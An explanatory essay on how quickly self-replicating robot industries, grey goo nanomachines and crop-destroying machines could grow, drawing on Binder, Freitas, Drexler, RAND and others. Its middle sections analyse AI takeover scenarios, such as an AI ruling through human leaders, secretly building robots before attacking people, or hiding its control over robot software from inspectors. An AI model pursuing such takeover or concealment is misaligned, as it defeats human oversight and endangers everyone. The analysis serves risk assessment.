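Binder gets similar results from the real tables. A fully automated economy would double roughly every year if it reinvested everything it could, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. Even with construction delays, an economy that reinvested everything it could would double in well under two years. He assumes no new technology beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a cost competitive with human workers.

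His article also shows why payback time is a poor guide to growth. He calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker who cost $30 an hour, yet the economy he describes takes about a year to double. Even if investors badly wanted more robots, they would have to wait for the rest of industry to grow.

Growth would start even more slowly, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make more. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, and the number of people working in factories might also rise during the boom.

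All this would start only after AGI arrived. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI and that he had failed to automate his own job.

### From a million robots to eight billion

If the number of machines doubles at a steady rate, the time needed to grow from *N*₀ machines to *N* is

time = doubling time × log₂(*N* ÷ *N*₀)

Growing from 1 million machines to 8 billion, one for every person alive, is an 8,000-fold increase. That takes 13 doublings, which multiply the starting number by 8,192.

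| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to reach 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Comparison with fruit flies | 13 weeks |
| Six months | Payback time of a $100,000 robot | 6.5 years |
| One year | Binder's estimate | 13 years |
| Two years | Roughly Binder's estimate without fossil fuels | 26 years |
| Two and a half years | MacAskill and Moorhouse's factory example | 32.5 years |

If the number of robots doubles every six months, a million become 64 million after three years and about a billion after five. Reaching 8 billion takes about six and a half years. Half of the machines are made during the last doubling, so the factories have to make 4 billion in the final six months. Starting with 10,000 robots instead of a million adds almost seven doublings, or a little over three years.

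This calculation is for robots that can work in factories, and a small drone needs much less material. Eight billion drones of 100 grams weigh 800,000 tonnes, as much as about 13 million humanoid robots of 60 kilograms. If weight were the only limit, an industry that started with a million humanoids could reach that weight in fewer than four doublings. But 8 billion drones would also need 8 billion computers and several times as many motors, so using less metal would not make those parts available sooner.

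### What would slow the doublings?

Raw materials look like a serious limit only for much larger industries. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that increasing the world's energy use a hundredfold with solar panels would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, while known and expected deposits hold 6.6 billion. They say better mining could extract copper from poorer rock, but miners would have to process nearly 17,000 tonnes of average rock for each tonne of copper.

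If eight billion robots each used 500 watts around the clock, together they would use 4 terawatts, roughly as much electricity as the world now generates. Supplying that with solar panels that averaged a fifth of their rated output would take about 110 million tonnes of copper, only 11 per cent of current reserves. Binder adds that mining makes up about 1 per cent of economic output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth. He expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

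Construction time is a stronger objection to a six-month doubling. Even Tesla's factory in Shanghai, an unusually fast project, took ten months to build. The effect of a delay follows from

*g* × e^(*gL*) = *r*

where *g* is the growth rate, *L* is the delay in years between paying for a robot and putting it to work, and *r* is how many times its own price a robot earns in a year. Suppose *r* is 2 and owners reinvest everything immediately. With no delay, the number of robots doubles about every four months. With a delay of two years, it doubles about every 14 months. Investors can shorten the wait by starting factories early, but only if they trust the forecasts of demand.

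Chips could cause longer delays. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly change the growth rate he estimates, but a buyer who can afford the higher price may still have to wait. His method assumes that an industry with twice the inputs makes twice the output. It also averages over all the firms in an industry, so it can't account for a company, such as ASML, that makes a machine nobody else can supply.

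Coordination problems would also slow growth. An economy grows fastest only if all its industries expand in the right proportions. A factory with enough steel but too few bearings still can't finish its robots. AI might plan production better than people, but planners would still have to correct mistakes by moving equipment or building more of it. That takes time, which is one reason growth in Binder's analysis is slower during the transition from today's economy than afterwards.

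People may also still have to do some of the work. Binder argues that if humans had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining ones. That is a little over four doublings, far short of 13. A robot industry that started small could grow further by recruiting people from elsewhere, but it would eventually run short of them. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. He may be right, but his tables contain no evidence about this.

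Governments could slow the process too. Binder doubts that they would stop it, because any country that allowed automated industry would soon be much richer than its neighbours. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much. This argument is more convincing for rivals such as the United States and China than for small countries that depend on imported chips.

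### Why would an AI system need robots?

An AI system that wanted to get rid of people would first have to replace the people who keep it running. Turchin makes this the central step in his scenario in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. Computers need constant electricity, and power stations and data centres need repairs, so an AI that killed its maintenance workers too early would soon shut down.

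In Turchin's scenario, the AI first takes power in one country, probably ruling through human leaders. It then has robots build more robots, including humanoids that can operate machinery designed for people. Turchin expects chip factories to be the main difficulty and thinks the build-up might take about a year. The AI would attack people only after it no longer depended on them.

Turchin's timetable is hard to reconcile with his other requirement, that the robot industry grow to a size comparable to the world economy. A country with 2 per cent of world output would need between five and six doublings. To complete them in a year, it would have to double its output about every nine weeks, several times faster than Binder's estimate. However, the AI may need less than Turchin requires. It could survive with a much smaller industry that could make chips, generate power and repair everything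 in it.

The need to survive without people also appears in work by RAND, an American research organisation. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, describes how a team of three tried to disprove its starting assumption that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change.

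The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. There are more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and widely spread for the explosions and their after-effects to kill everyone. Vermeer considers extinction by engineered disease plausible, although a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. In the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team is more guarded, saying it could not determine whether extinction by disease was likely but could not rule it out.

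Ordinary climate change would also leave survivors. The team did find that deliberately mass-producing much stronger greenhouse gases was a real extinction threat, but was unclear about what AI would contribute. Vermeer stresses that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people, and be able to keep working without them.

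RAND did not study robot armies as a separate route, so its findings don't rule them out. The last requirement still matters for all three routes, because an AI would have to keep acting after society collapsed to reach the remaining survivors. As long as the power grid depends on people to run it, killing most people would probably stop the AI too.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a much more intelligent system need not limit itself to three methods and could take control without killing many people. The group cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The bombing killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly 0.01 per cent.

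The first objection is fair, since examining three routes can't exclude a fourth. The Rotterdam comparison leaves out the army that had already invaded the country. But conquest does require far fewer deaths than extinction, which weakens the case that a hostile AI must build robots first. An AI that ruled people could order them to maintain its power stations, and would need robots only if it later wanted to do without people.

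### What would a hidden build-up have to conceal?

Finished machines may be the easiest part to hide. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a beetle-sized drone for every person could fit in one large aircraft hangar, and so might be built quickly and in secret. They allow 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres for each drone but miscalculate the volume as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. With the correct volume, 8 billion drones would take up 256,000 cubic metres and only just fit in their example hangar, with no gaps between them.

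A hangar would hide the finished drones but not the industry needed to make them. Making 8 billion drones in one year would require finishing about 250 every second. The owner would have to conceal the factories, their suppliers, the deliveries of metal and chemicals, and the purchases of chips and motors. Workers would also have to keep the secret until robots could replace them.

The electricity use would be just as hard to hide. At 500 watts each, a million working robots would use 500 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. A hundred million would need about 50 such reactors. Nearly all that energy ends up as heat, which would have to be removed even from underground factories. Turchin expects an AI to build underground, but notes that doing so would rule out sunlight as a power source and admits that hiding the industry could be difficult.

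Russia's experience suggests that even a state at war struggles to keep a large factory secret. An independent analyst has used satellite images to follow the expansion of Russia's main Geran plant, and the plans for the carbon-fibre plant leaked. Small workshops are harder to find, as Romanenko's difficulty in counting FPV drones shows. But they depend on parts from large factories, so an investigator could look for unusual orders of motors and chips.

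Outsiders would not have to notice the build-up at the start. If they discovered it at 1 per cent of its final size, between six and seven doublings would remain. Those would take more than three years if each doubling took six months, or more than six years if each took a year.

An owner might not need to hide the factories. If robots were already common in homes and workplaces, a country could openly build millions of them for ordinary work. Turchin mentions that in such a fully robotised world, an AI might take over without its own secret industry. Inspectors could then count every robot and still miss the danger, because the AI would only have to hide its control over their software.

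## Could machines feed and multiply in the open?

The robot industries in those estimates run on mains electricity and delivered parts. Machines that multiplied in fields or forests would have to find their own energy and building materials. A few robots have gathered their own energy, though usually too little to do much work, and none has made new parts from what it gathered. Nobody knows how to build microscopic machines that could consume all life, though no known law of physics rules them out.

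### A locust and a small drone

The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) puts the energy in fat at 39 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. A good lithium-ion battery holds about 0.9 MJ per kilogram, and very small ones often hold only half that. A desert locust weighs about 2 grams, of which perhaps a tenth is fat. In flight it uses roughly 90 watts of food energy per kilogram of body weight, so its fat could keep it in the air for about 12 hours.

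The Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadcopter popular with researchers, flies for about seven minutes. Its 7-gram battery holds 3.3 kilojoules (kJ), less than half the energy in the locust's 0.2 grams of fat. The quadcopter needs about 290 watts per kilogram to fly, three times as much as the locust. After each flight, it needs around 40 minutes on a charger, while a locust can refuel wherever there are leaves.

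Fat's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, because muscles waste most of the energy they use. If a locust turns a tenth of its fat's energy into useful work, and a small motor does the same with half of its battery's energy, fat is still about nine times as good as a battery, down from 43 times.

Sunlight can replace the battery if the aircraft is light enough. In 2024 engineers at Beihang University in China described the CoulombFly in *Nature*. It weighs 4.2 grams and measures 20 centimetres across. It flew for an hour in natural sunlight on just over half a watt, or about 135 watts per kilogram. But it carried little besides solar cells, power electronics and a motor, so it had no tools for acting on a plant.

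Smaller flying robots have done less well without external power. Harvard's RoboBee X-Wing, which weighs about a quarter of a gram, flew for less than a second in 2019 under lamps around three times as bright as sunlight. In 2025, a flapping robot from MIT that weighs three quarters of a gram hovered for 1,000 seconds, but it drew its power through a wire.

### One day's energy for a robotic locust

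Suppose a robotic locust weighs 20 grams, including a 6-gram battery. Each day it flies for one hour, works on the ground for seven and rests for sixteen. Flying takes 4 watts. Per kilogram, that is more than the CoulombFly needs and less than the Crazyflie needs. Ground work, including the camera and computer, takes 0.2 watts, and resting takes 0.01. The daily total is

(4 W × 1 h) + (0.2 W × 7 h) + (0.01 W × 16 h) ≈ 5.6 watt-hours, or 20 kJ

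The table compares three ways to supply it. The sunlight row uses Freitas's range of 100 to 400 watts per square metre for visible light. Direct noon sun is stronger, but a panel on a robot would often be tilted away from the sun or shaded by the crop. The plant rows assume that leaves are 80 per cent water and contain 17 MJ per kilogram of dry matter.

| Energy source | What it supplies | What a 20 kJ day requires |
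|---|---|---|
| Battery, 0.9 MJ per kilogram | 5.4 kJ per charge | Nearly four full charges |
| Solar panel of 50 square centimetres, 20 per cent efficient, eight hours of light | 2.9 to 11.5 kJ a day | A panel of 87 to 350 square centimetres |
| Leaves, 1 per cent of their energy turned into electricity | 34 kJ per kilogram | 590 grams of leaves, 29 times the robot's weight |
| Leaves, 10 per cent turned into electricity | 340 kJ per kilogram | 59 grams of leaves, three times the robot's weight |

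Batteries would work if somebody put chargers in the field. A million such robots would use about 5,600 kilowatt-hours a day, which would cost only about $560 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The difficulty is providing enough chargers for every robot to reach one within a few minutes' flight, several times a day.

Flying uses more than 70 per cent of the energy budget. A robot that only walked would need about 5.6 kJ a day, and the solar panel in the table could supply twice that in good light. Such a robot could therefore keep going for as long as the weather stayed good and its parts lasted, although it would cover much less ground than a locust.

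Plant matter is the least promising energy source. At 1 per cent efficiency, the robot would have to gather and process almost four times its own weight in leaves every working hour. A real locust eats about its own weight, 2 grams, in a day. If its gut absorbs half the energy in that food, it gets 3.4 kJ, enough for around five hours of flight.

### Robots that gathered their own fuel

Robots that feed themselves have existed in some form since about 2000, when researchers in Bristol built SlugBot. *Towards True Robot Autonomy*, from the University of the West of England, describes a plan for the robot to hunt slugs and for a separate digester to ferment them into biogas. A fuel cell would turn the gas into electricity, and robots would return to the station to recharge. In *SlugBot*, an early progress report, Kelly describes a prototype that could "detect and almost collect" plastic slugs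 in the laboratory while ignoring stones.

According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, the prototype robot eventually caught slugs without trouble, but its fuel system would never have produced enough energy from them for it to work unaided.

The same group then moved the digestion on board the robot. *Energetically autonomous robots*, by Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, describes EcoBot-II, which carried microbial fuel cells, where bacteria break down food and release electrons that flow through a circuit as a current. The team tried sugar, fruit and dead flies as fuel. The cells produced enough current for the robot to turn its wheels now and then, measure the temperature and send the reading by radio.

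Its successor, EcoBot-III, ran on houseflies and partially treated sewage and got rid of its own waste. It sustained itself for up to seven days but used only about 1 per cent of the energy in its food, which is the efficiency given in the table's third row. Microbial fuel cells suit a sensor that can wait between readings, but they are much too weak to keep a 20-gram machine in the air.

Water makes feeding easier, because it supports the robot's weight and brings food to it. *Towards Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots* (Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2016) describes a design for a soft mouth and artificial stomach that would let a swimming robot take in organic matter from its surroundings. IEEE Spectrum describes a related Bristol machine, the Row-bot, which draws energy from the water it swims in. Neither design would transfer easily to a wheat field.

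The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, or EATR, was a much larger project. The American company Robotic Technology conceived it in 2003 as a military vehicle that would find and burn plants for power, so it could drive indefinitely without ordinary fuel. The US defence research agency DARPA funded it through an $850,000 small-business contract, according to Biodiesel Magazine.

EATR's makers got as far as building its engine system. Renewable Carbon's *Peaceful Diet* reports that in July 2009 the engine company Cyclone Power announced it had connected a steam generator to a compact biomass furnace. Together they produced enough steam for a 16-horsepower engine. Engadget's *EATR's engine officially complete, and this robot's one step closer to reality* later reported that the finished engine produced up to 18 horsepower, and repeated the makers' assurance that the robot would not feed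 on animals or people.

The team still had to develop the robot's ability to forage. Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* explains that existing software for self-driving vehicles treated vegetation as an obstacle, so the team had to write some that treated it as a goal. The robot also had to chop plants up, grab the pieces and load them into the furnace. The project's second phase was due to end in April 2010 with a demonstration of the engine and furnace powering a vehicle.

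*EATR* (Finkelstein, 2010), a set of slides revised that June, still presented the vehicle as a concept. Finkelstein runs Robotic Technology, whose undated *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) Project* page describes it as "advancing toward" further development and commercialisation. No one seems to have since publicly demonstrated a complete vehicle that gathered its own fuel.

EATR's fuel consumption also suggests why. If a 16-horsepower (12-kilowatt) engine turned a tenth of the fuel's heat into work, it would burn about 23 kilograms of dry wood an hour at full power. Green crops would be a worse fuel, because boiling off the water in a kilogram of fresh leaves takes about 2.1 MJ of the roughly 3.4 MJ they contain.

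### Building materials from a field

A machine that multiplied in the open would need materials for its copies as well as energy, and the materials would be harder to get because living things contain very little of what robots are made of. A kilogram of fresh leaves holds a few milligrams of copper at most. A 20-gram robot with 2 grams of copper in its motors and wiring might have to strip and process about a tonne of leaves to get enough copper for one copy. It would then have to make the copper into insulated wire.

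Soil contains far more metal and silicon than plants do, but mostly as oxides and other compounds. Turning these into magnets and chips requires the furnaces, purification equipment and clean rooms that make closure so hard even in a factory. A robotic locust would have to carry this equipment or travel with machines that did.

Living matter is rich in carbon, which makes up about 23 per cent of its weight. A machine made mainly of carbon could use living matter as both fuel and building material. It would have to assemble itself molecule by molecule, because no other known way of turning leaves into working parts would fit inside it.

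### Drexler's warning

The replicators in Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* were machines of this kind, which he called molecular assemblers. They would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants. An assembler could build almost anything, including another assembler. Freitas and Merkle quote his warning that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He also imagined artificial plants that would crowd out real ones, even if their leaves were no more efficient than solar cells.

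Freitas tried to put numbers on the danger in 2000. He estimated that the simplest free-living replicator would need about 70 million atoms, including two arms and a small computer. At a million placements a second per arm, the arms would take 35 seconds just to put the atoms in place, and Freitas allows about 100 seconds for a copy. Without any other limits, the time to consume the living world is

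*t* = *τ* × ln(*M* ÷ *M*₀)

where *τ* is the copying time, *M*₀ is the mass of the first machine and *M* is the final mass of all the machines. Living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in his estimate, so its carbon could supply at most 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. The first machine weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. The logarithm comes to 76, and 76 times 100 seconds is just over two hours.

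The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to divide, and they can digest only certain foods. Freitas's replicator would have to copy itself about ten times as fast while eating wood, leaves, skin and shell. He offers the two-hour figure as a starting point and then works out what would lengthen it.

### What would slow grey goo down?

Distance is the weakest limit. Tiny machines can't fly much faster than the wind carries them, about 10 metres per second, so spreading around the world from one place would take almost a month. Starting from 100 places would cut that to about three days, because the time shrinks with the square root of the number of starting points. Freitas concludes that distance alone can't rule out a very fast conversion.

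Scarce elements could matter more. The carbon-based machine parts that engineers had designed on paper were 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, while the human body is only 0.2 per cent sulphur. A replicator that had to wait for enough sulphur could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, or more than an hour instead of 100 seconds. Designs that needed less sulphur would avoid much of this delay, so the limit depends on the design.

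Energy is harder to design around. Drexler estimated that ordinary, wasteful methods of molecular construction would use about 100 MJ for each kilogram they produced. Wood contains 19 MJ per kilogram, so for every kilogram of new machines, the replicators would have to burn more than 5 kilograms of wood for energy and take apart another 4 for carbon. If they consumed all living matter, only about a tenth of its weight would become machines, but the rest would still be destroyed, leaving ash and sludge.

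Replicators could run on sunlight, but it supplies energy slowly. Freitas considers machines that live on bare rock and build themselves from silicon, aluminium and other common elements. Even if they covered all the land and used sunlight with 30 per cent efficiency, they would need 2.6 years for their combined weight to match that of all living matter.

A very slow attack would fail because life grows back. Freitas estimates that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year to outpace regrowth.

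He considers waste heat the most restrictive limit. Nearly all the energy the machines used would end up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The extra heat that a warmer surface can get rid of is

*P* = 4π*R*²*εσT*⁴ − *S*

Here *R* is the Earth's radius, *ε* is how well the surface radiates (0.97 in his calculation), *σ* is a physical constant, *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins and *S* is the sunlight the Earth already absorbs. In this simple model the normal temperature is 281 kelvins. With 4°C of warming, the surface could lose an extra 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times the power humanity uses.

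Freitas then multiplies 100 MJ per kilogram by the 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, which gives 5 × 10²³ joules. At 10¹⁶ watts, releasing that much heat takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which he rounds to 20 months. Machines that worked faster would heat the planet more and so be easier to detect.

This figure is probably too high. By Freitas's own estimate, burning every living thing on Earth would release only about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat he assumes. The machines could make up the difference with sunlight, but most of that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Releasing 10²³ joules without causing more than 4°C of warming would take about four months, or just over five if the surface radiates heat as poorly as he says it does.

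But the 4°C threshold is also too high. Freitas chose it as roughly the amount of warming that climate monitoring would immediately detect. Scientists now track changes in global temperature of a fraction of a degree, so they would notice the warming much sooner.

### Would anyone have time to stop it?

The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed the calculations but thought the conclusion was far too reassuring. He pointed out that the 20-month case makes sense only if the aim is to consume the world undetected. People would notice a missing city long before they noticed the warming, so replicating so slowly would serve no purpose.

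Finney preferred another of Freitas's examples, in which the planet warms by about 19°C and the machines complete their last 17 doublings in about seven months. That example still assumes 100 MJ per kilogram, and Finney thought machines designed to avoid detection would waste less energy. Plants use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 MJ per kilogram, the last 17 doublings would take about three weeks.

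The limited fuel supply gives the same answer without assuming better machines. At that temperature, the surface could shed all 10²³ joules of energy in living things in about 22 days. Finney may have been too optimistic about the machines' efficiency, but his timescale is a better guide than Freitas's.

He went too far when he suggested that the best possible machines could finish in as little as 76 seconds. That number assumes the machines copy themselves in one second, which Freitas calls probably unachievable, and it ignores heat. Even at 0.1 MJ per kilogram, the theoretical minimum Drexler proposed, Freitas's table shows that the last doubling alone would have to take about 1,000 seconds to keep the surface below the boiling point of water.

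Finney's more important objection was about defence. Freitas shows that people could detect replicators and then treats stopping them as the easier part. In one of his examples, some 10²¹ microscopic monitors would visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney noted that these monitors would be among the most advanced machines imaginable, while the attackers would be less efficient than grass. If the replicators were built first, nobody would have the monitors to stop them.

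Another case in Freitas's paper supports him. Freitas imagines replicators that float in the air, build themselves from its gases and run on sunlight. They would stop multiplying exponentially once they shaded one another, but by then they would have blocked out the sun. He calculates that they would go from blocking 1 per cent of sunlight to blocking all of it in only three and a half hours. That would leave little time to respond, but he suggests that dust monitors could detect the replicators earlier.

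### Can anyone build an assembler?

All these calculations assume that assemblers are possible, which the chemist Richard Smalley denied. Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, made his case in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a 2001 Scientific American article. The magazine said such robots would never arrive.

Freitas and Merkle quote Smalley's two main objections. The first was "fat fingers". In an ordinary reaction, five to 15 atoms near the reaction site move together in a space about a nanometre across. Controlling each atom would take several manipulators, which are also made of atoms and wouldn't fit. The second was "sticky fingers", because an atom might bond to the manipulator and not come off in the right place.

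Freitas and Merkle reply that many reactions have only two reactants. One can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other to it, as experimenters have done with a scanning tunnelling microscope. They also point to the ribosome, which puts amino acids in place one after another. Every living cell does this, so positioning molecules one at a time can't be impossible in principle.

Drexler and Smalley debated molecular assemblers in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler wrote that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, would guide whole molecules and would not need fingers to handle single atoms. Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that living things can't make steel, copper or silicon crystals. An assembler that relied on similar chemistry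 would have the same limits.

Drexler then said that his machines would work more like a factory, without enzymes, using conveyors and positioning devices to bring molecules together in the right orientation and keep unwanted ones apart. Smalley thought this was a fantasy. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but mostly not the one you want. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

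Neither man proved his case. Ribosomes assemble molecules to a plan, but that does not prove a machine could do so with diamond in a vacuum. Smalley gave good reasons to expect difficulty but did not show that every possible design must fail. As Freitas and Merkle say, one working design would refute him.

No such design has appeared. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle suggested, by analogy with the history of larger replicators, that the first molecular assembler or molecular factory might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They added that progress would depend more on funding than on technical difficulty. The missed date counts against the view that funding was the only obstacle, though it doesn't prove Smalley right.

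### Drexler changes his emphasis

By 2004 Drexler himself thought grey goo was a distraction. That June he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", in which they questioned why anyone who could build molecular machines would make them small, mobile and able to reproduce. Their argument doesn't depend on whether assemblers are possible.

Phoenix and Drexler proposed putting the machines in a factory instead. Tiny devices fixed in place would join molecules into small parts, larger devices would join those into bigger parts, and so on up to a finished product. The factory could make the parts of another factory, so production could still grow exponentially. But no device would need to move around, collect its own raw materials or carry a complete set of instructions. According to the Foresight Institute's guidelines, a device removed from such a factory would stop working,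 like a light bulb pulled from its socket.

*You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) describes the likely result as a bulky box with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a desktop printer. Drexler did not withdraw the claim that runaway replicators are physically possible, but he argued that they would be difficult to build and that nobody had a good reason to build them. He still thought it had been right to describe the dangers in 1986, though he regretted the catchy name "grey goo".

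The argument against accidental grey goo is strong. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of what grey goo would need. A replicator would have to move through the environment, protect itself with a shell, carry all its instructions, and break down whatever chemicals it met to build copies of itself. A factory device needs only a small part of the last ability, and it couldn't acquire the others through a fault.

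### What remains of deliberate misuse

A manufacturer with an efficient factory has no reason to build a free-living replicator, but someone who wanted to do as much harm as possible might not care about efficiency. Freitas made this point in 2006. He accepted that free-living replicators are unnecessary, but said that people might still build them, and he favoured a ban.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology sees almost no military value in grey goo. An army that could make anything molecule by molecule would get more use from weapons it could aim and switch off. Phoenix and Drexler also consider ordinary weapons made in molecular factories the greater danger, because they would be easier to build and more attractive to governments. The remaining potential builders of grey goo are blackmailers, people who want to destroy everything and, in the center's view, irresponsible hobbyists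 like those who write computer viruses.

The comparison with hobbyists is weak for now. Someone writing a computer virus starts with a working computer, a network of identical machines and other people's software tools. A replicator's designer would have to invent the equivalent of all three. Freitas thinks replicators able to eat the whole living world could come only from a long, deliberate effort or from experiments meant to create artificial life. The danger from small groups would become serious only if molecular factories were common and somebody published a working design.

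Simpler replicators might come sooner. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk would come from simple machines that fed on a single uniform, energy-rich material, since they wouldn't need the chemistry to digest anything else. They could do expensive damage without threatening all life. If Smalley was right that precise chemistry needs water, the nearer danger would be biological, such as mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical cells built from mirror images of life's usual molecules.

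Someone who only wanted to ruin crops could use factory-built robots. The energy budget suggests that walking robots could run on sunlight until their parts wore out.

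## Could machines destroy enough crops to starve people?

Machines could cut down a country's crops with little fuel, but people would starve only if they couldn't get food elsewhere. Nobody has used robots to destroy crops on a large scale, so the best evidence comes from locust swarms, the work rates of ordinary farm machinery, and past cases of governments spraying crops from the air.

### What real locusts destroy

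The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates that a square kilometre of desert locust swarm holds 40 to 80 million adults. If each locust eats 2 grams a day, 40 million eat 80 tonnes a day. FAO's *Le criquet pèlerin* equates this to the food eaten by 35,000 people at 2.3 kilograms each per day. The comparison is by weight, and a kilogram of leaves contains much less nourishment than a kilogram of human food.

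One swarm in Kenya in January 2020 measured 40 by 60 kilometres. At the lower density, it would have held 96 billion locusts and eaten 192,000 tonnes a day, as much as 83 million people eat. Kenya's population is far smaller than that, yet the country did not have a famine that year. The amount locusts can eat is therefore a poor guide to how much food people lose, partly because locusts also eat wild shrubs, trees and grass.

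Losses in Ethiopia followed a similar pattern. By spring 2020, locusts had damaged about 200,000 hectares of cropland and more than 1.3 million hectares of pasture, according to FAO's *Taking anticipatory action to protect livelihoods and food security* (2020). The country lost 356,000 tonnes of cereals, just over 1 per cent of a national harvest of nearly 30 million tonnes. Yet more than 800,000 farming households bore the loss, and about a million people needed emergency food.

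A second wave peaked that October and November. The World Bank's *Locust Invasion in Ethiopia* reported fears that it would be 20 times as severe as the first, when the country also faced war, floods and COVID-19 restrictions. If cereal losses had grown 20-fold, they would have reached about 7 million tonnes, almost a quarter of the harvest. Ethiopia's official harvest figures show no fall of that size.

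Some families fared much worse than average. In late 2020 the Food Security and Nutrition Working Group (FSNWG), a regional body, surveyed farming households by phone in the affected parts of Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia. According to FSNWG's *East Africa Regional Desert Locust Impact Monitoring*, 38 per cent of households with crops in the field had lost some of those crops to locusts. Of those households, 69 per cent called their losses high or very high, so about a quarter of all households with crops in the field reported heavy losses. The share with any losses ranged from 16 per cent in Kenya to 44 per cent in Ethiopia.

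The outbreak reached 23 countries at its height (Newsom, Koli and Sebesvari, *Technical Report*). FAO and its partners fought it in the Horn of Africa and Yemen with hundreds of ground teams and up to 20 aircraft at a time, according to PreventionWeb's *Real-time evaluation of FAO's response to the desert locust upsurge 2020–2021*. They treated 2.3 million hectares in two years. FAO's *Desert locust crisis (2020–2021)* puts the cost at $230.5 million and estimates that the campaign prevented 4.5 million tonnes of crop losses.

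FAO was judging its own work, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. But 4.5 million tonnes is only 0.15 per cent of the world's current annual cereal harvest. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, the locusts would have threatened a region with hunger without causing a world shortage. The main grain-growing areas are spread over several continents, mostly beyond the range of any one swarm.

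Locusts also multiply much faster than any factory. FAO's *Desert Locust* says their numbers can grow 20-fold every three months, which means doubling about every three weeks. Binder's automated economy would take about a year to double. But locusts can't sustain that pace for long because they need moist soil to lay their eggs and plants to eat. Robot production would instead depend on the supply of chips and motors.

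### How much work would it take to clear the fields?

Locusts destroy plants by eating them, but a machine only has to cut them. If a hectare of green wheat carries 20 tonnes of fresh plants, a square kilometre carries 2,000 tonnes, and 40 million locusts would need 25 days to eat it all. They would ruin the crop sooner, because a half-eaten plant may yield no grain. One large mowing machine could cut the same square kilometre in two working days.

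A windrower is a self-propelled mower that cuts a crop and lays it in rows. One that is 25 feet (7.6 metres) wide covers 15.4 acres (just over 6 hectares) an hour, allowing for turning and stops, according to Iowa State University Extension's *Self-Propelled Harvesting and Spraying*. The extension's *Estimating the Field Capacity of Farm Machines* gives a rate of 5.6 to 12.6 acres an hour for mowers that also crush the stems, depending on their width.

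The number of machine-days needed is

machine-days = area ÷ (hectares per hour × hours per day)

A machine that clears 6 hectares an hour for ten hours a day clears 60 hectares a day. A fuel table from Iowa State University Extension lists a windrower's diesel use as 0.45 gallons per acre, or 4.2 litres per hectare, which contains about 150 MJ. The table below applies these rates to a district with 50,000 hectares of cereals, a country with 10 million, and the world, which harvests roughly 730 million hectares a year.

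| Area to clear | Machine-days | Machines needed to finish in 30 days | Diesel | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District, 50,000 hectares | 830 | 28 | 210,000 litres | 7.5 million MJ |
| Country, 10 million hectares | 170,000 | 5,600 | 42 million litres | 1.5 billion MJ |
| World, 730 million hectares | 12 million | 410,000 | 3.1 billion litres | 110 billion MJ |

Destroying the world's crops would take about a fifth of the oil that people use in a day, so energy is clearly not the obstacle. The number of machines needed is also within reason, since American farms alone have about four million tractors. Neither result is surprising, because farmers already cut down almost the entire world cereal crop every year.

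Unlike farmers, an attacker would not have permission to work in the fields. The calculation assumes that machines move between fields instantly, never break down and meet no resistance. It also treats all cereal land as large, flat, dry fields, although much of the world's rice grows in small flooded plots. 5,600 large machines working in the open for a month would also be impossible to miss.

Cutting a crop doesn't always destroy it. Farmers cut grain with windrowers to prepare it for harvest, so people could gather some of the cut grain, and they could resow some of the fields. The table gives only the work needed to cut the crop once. Keeping people from getting any food from the land would take more.

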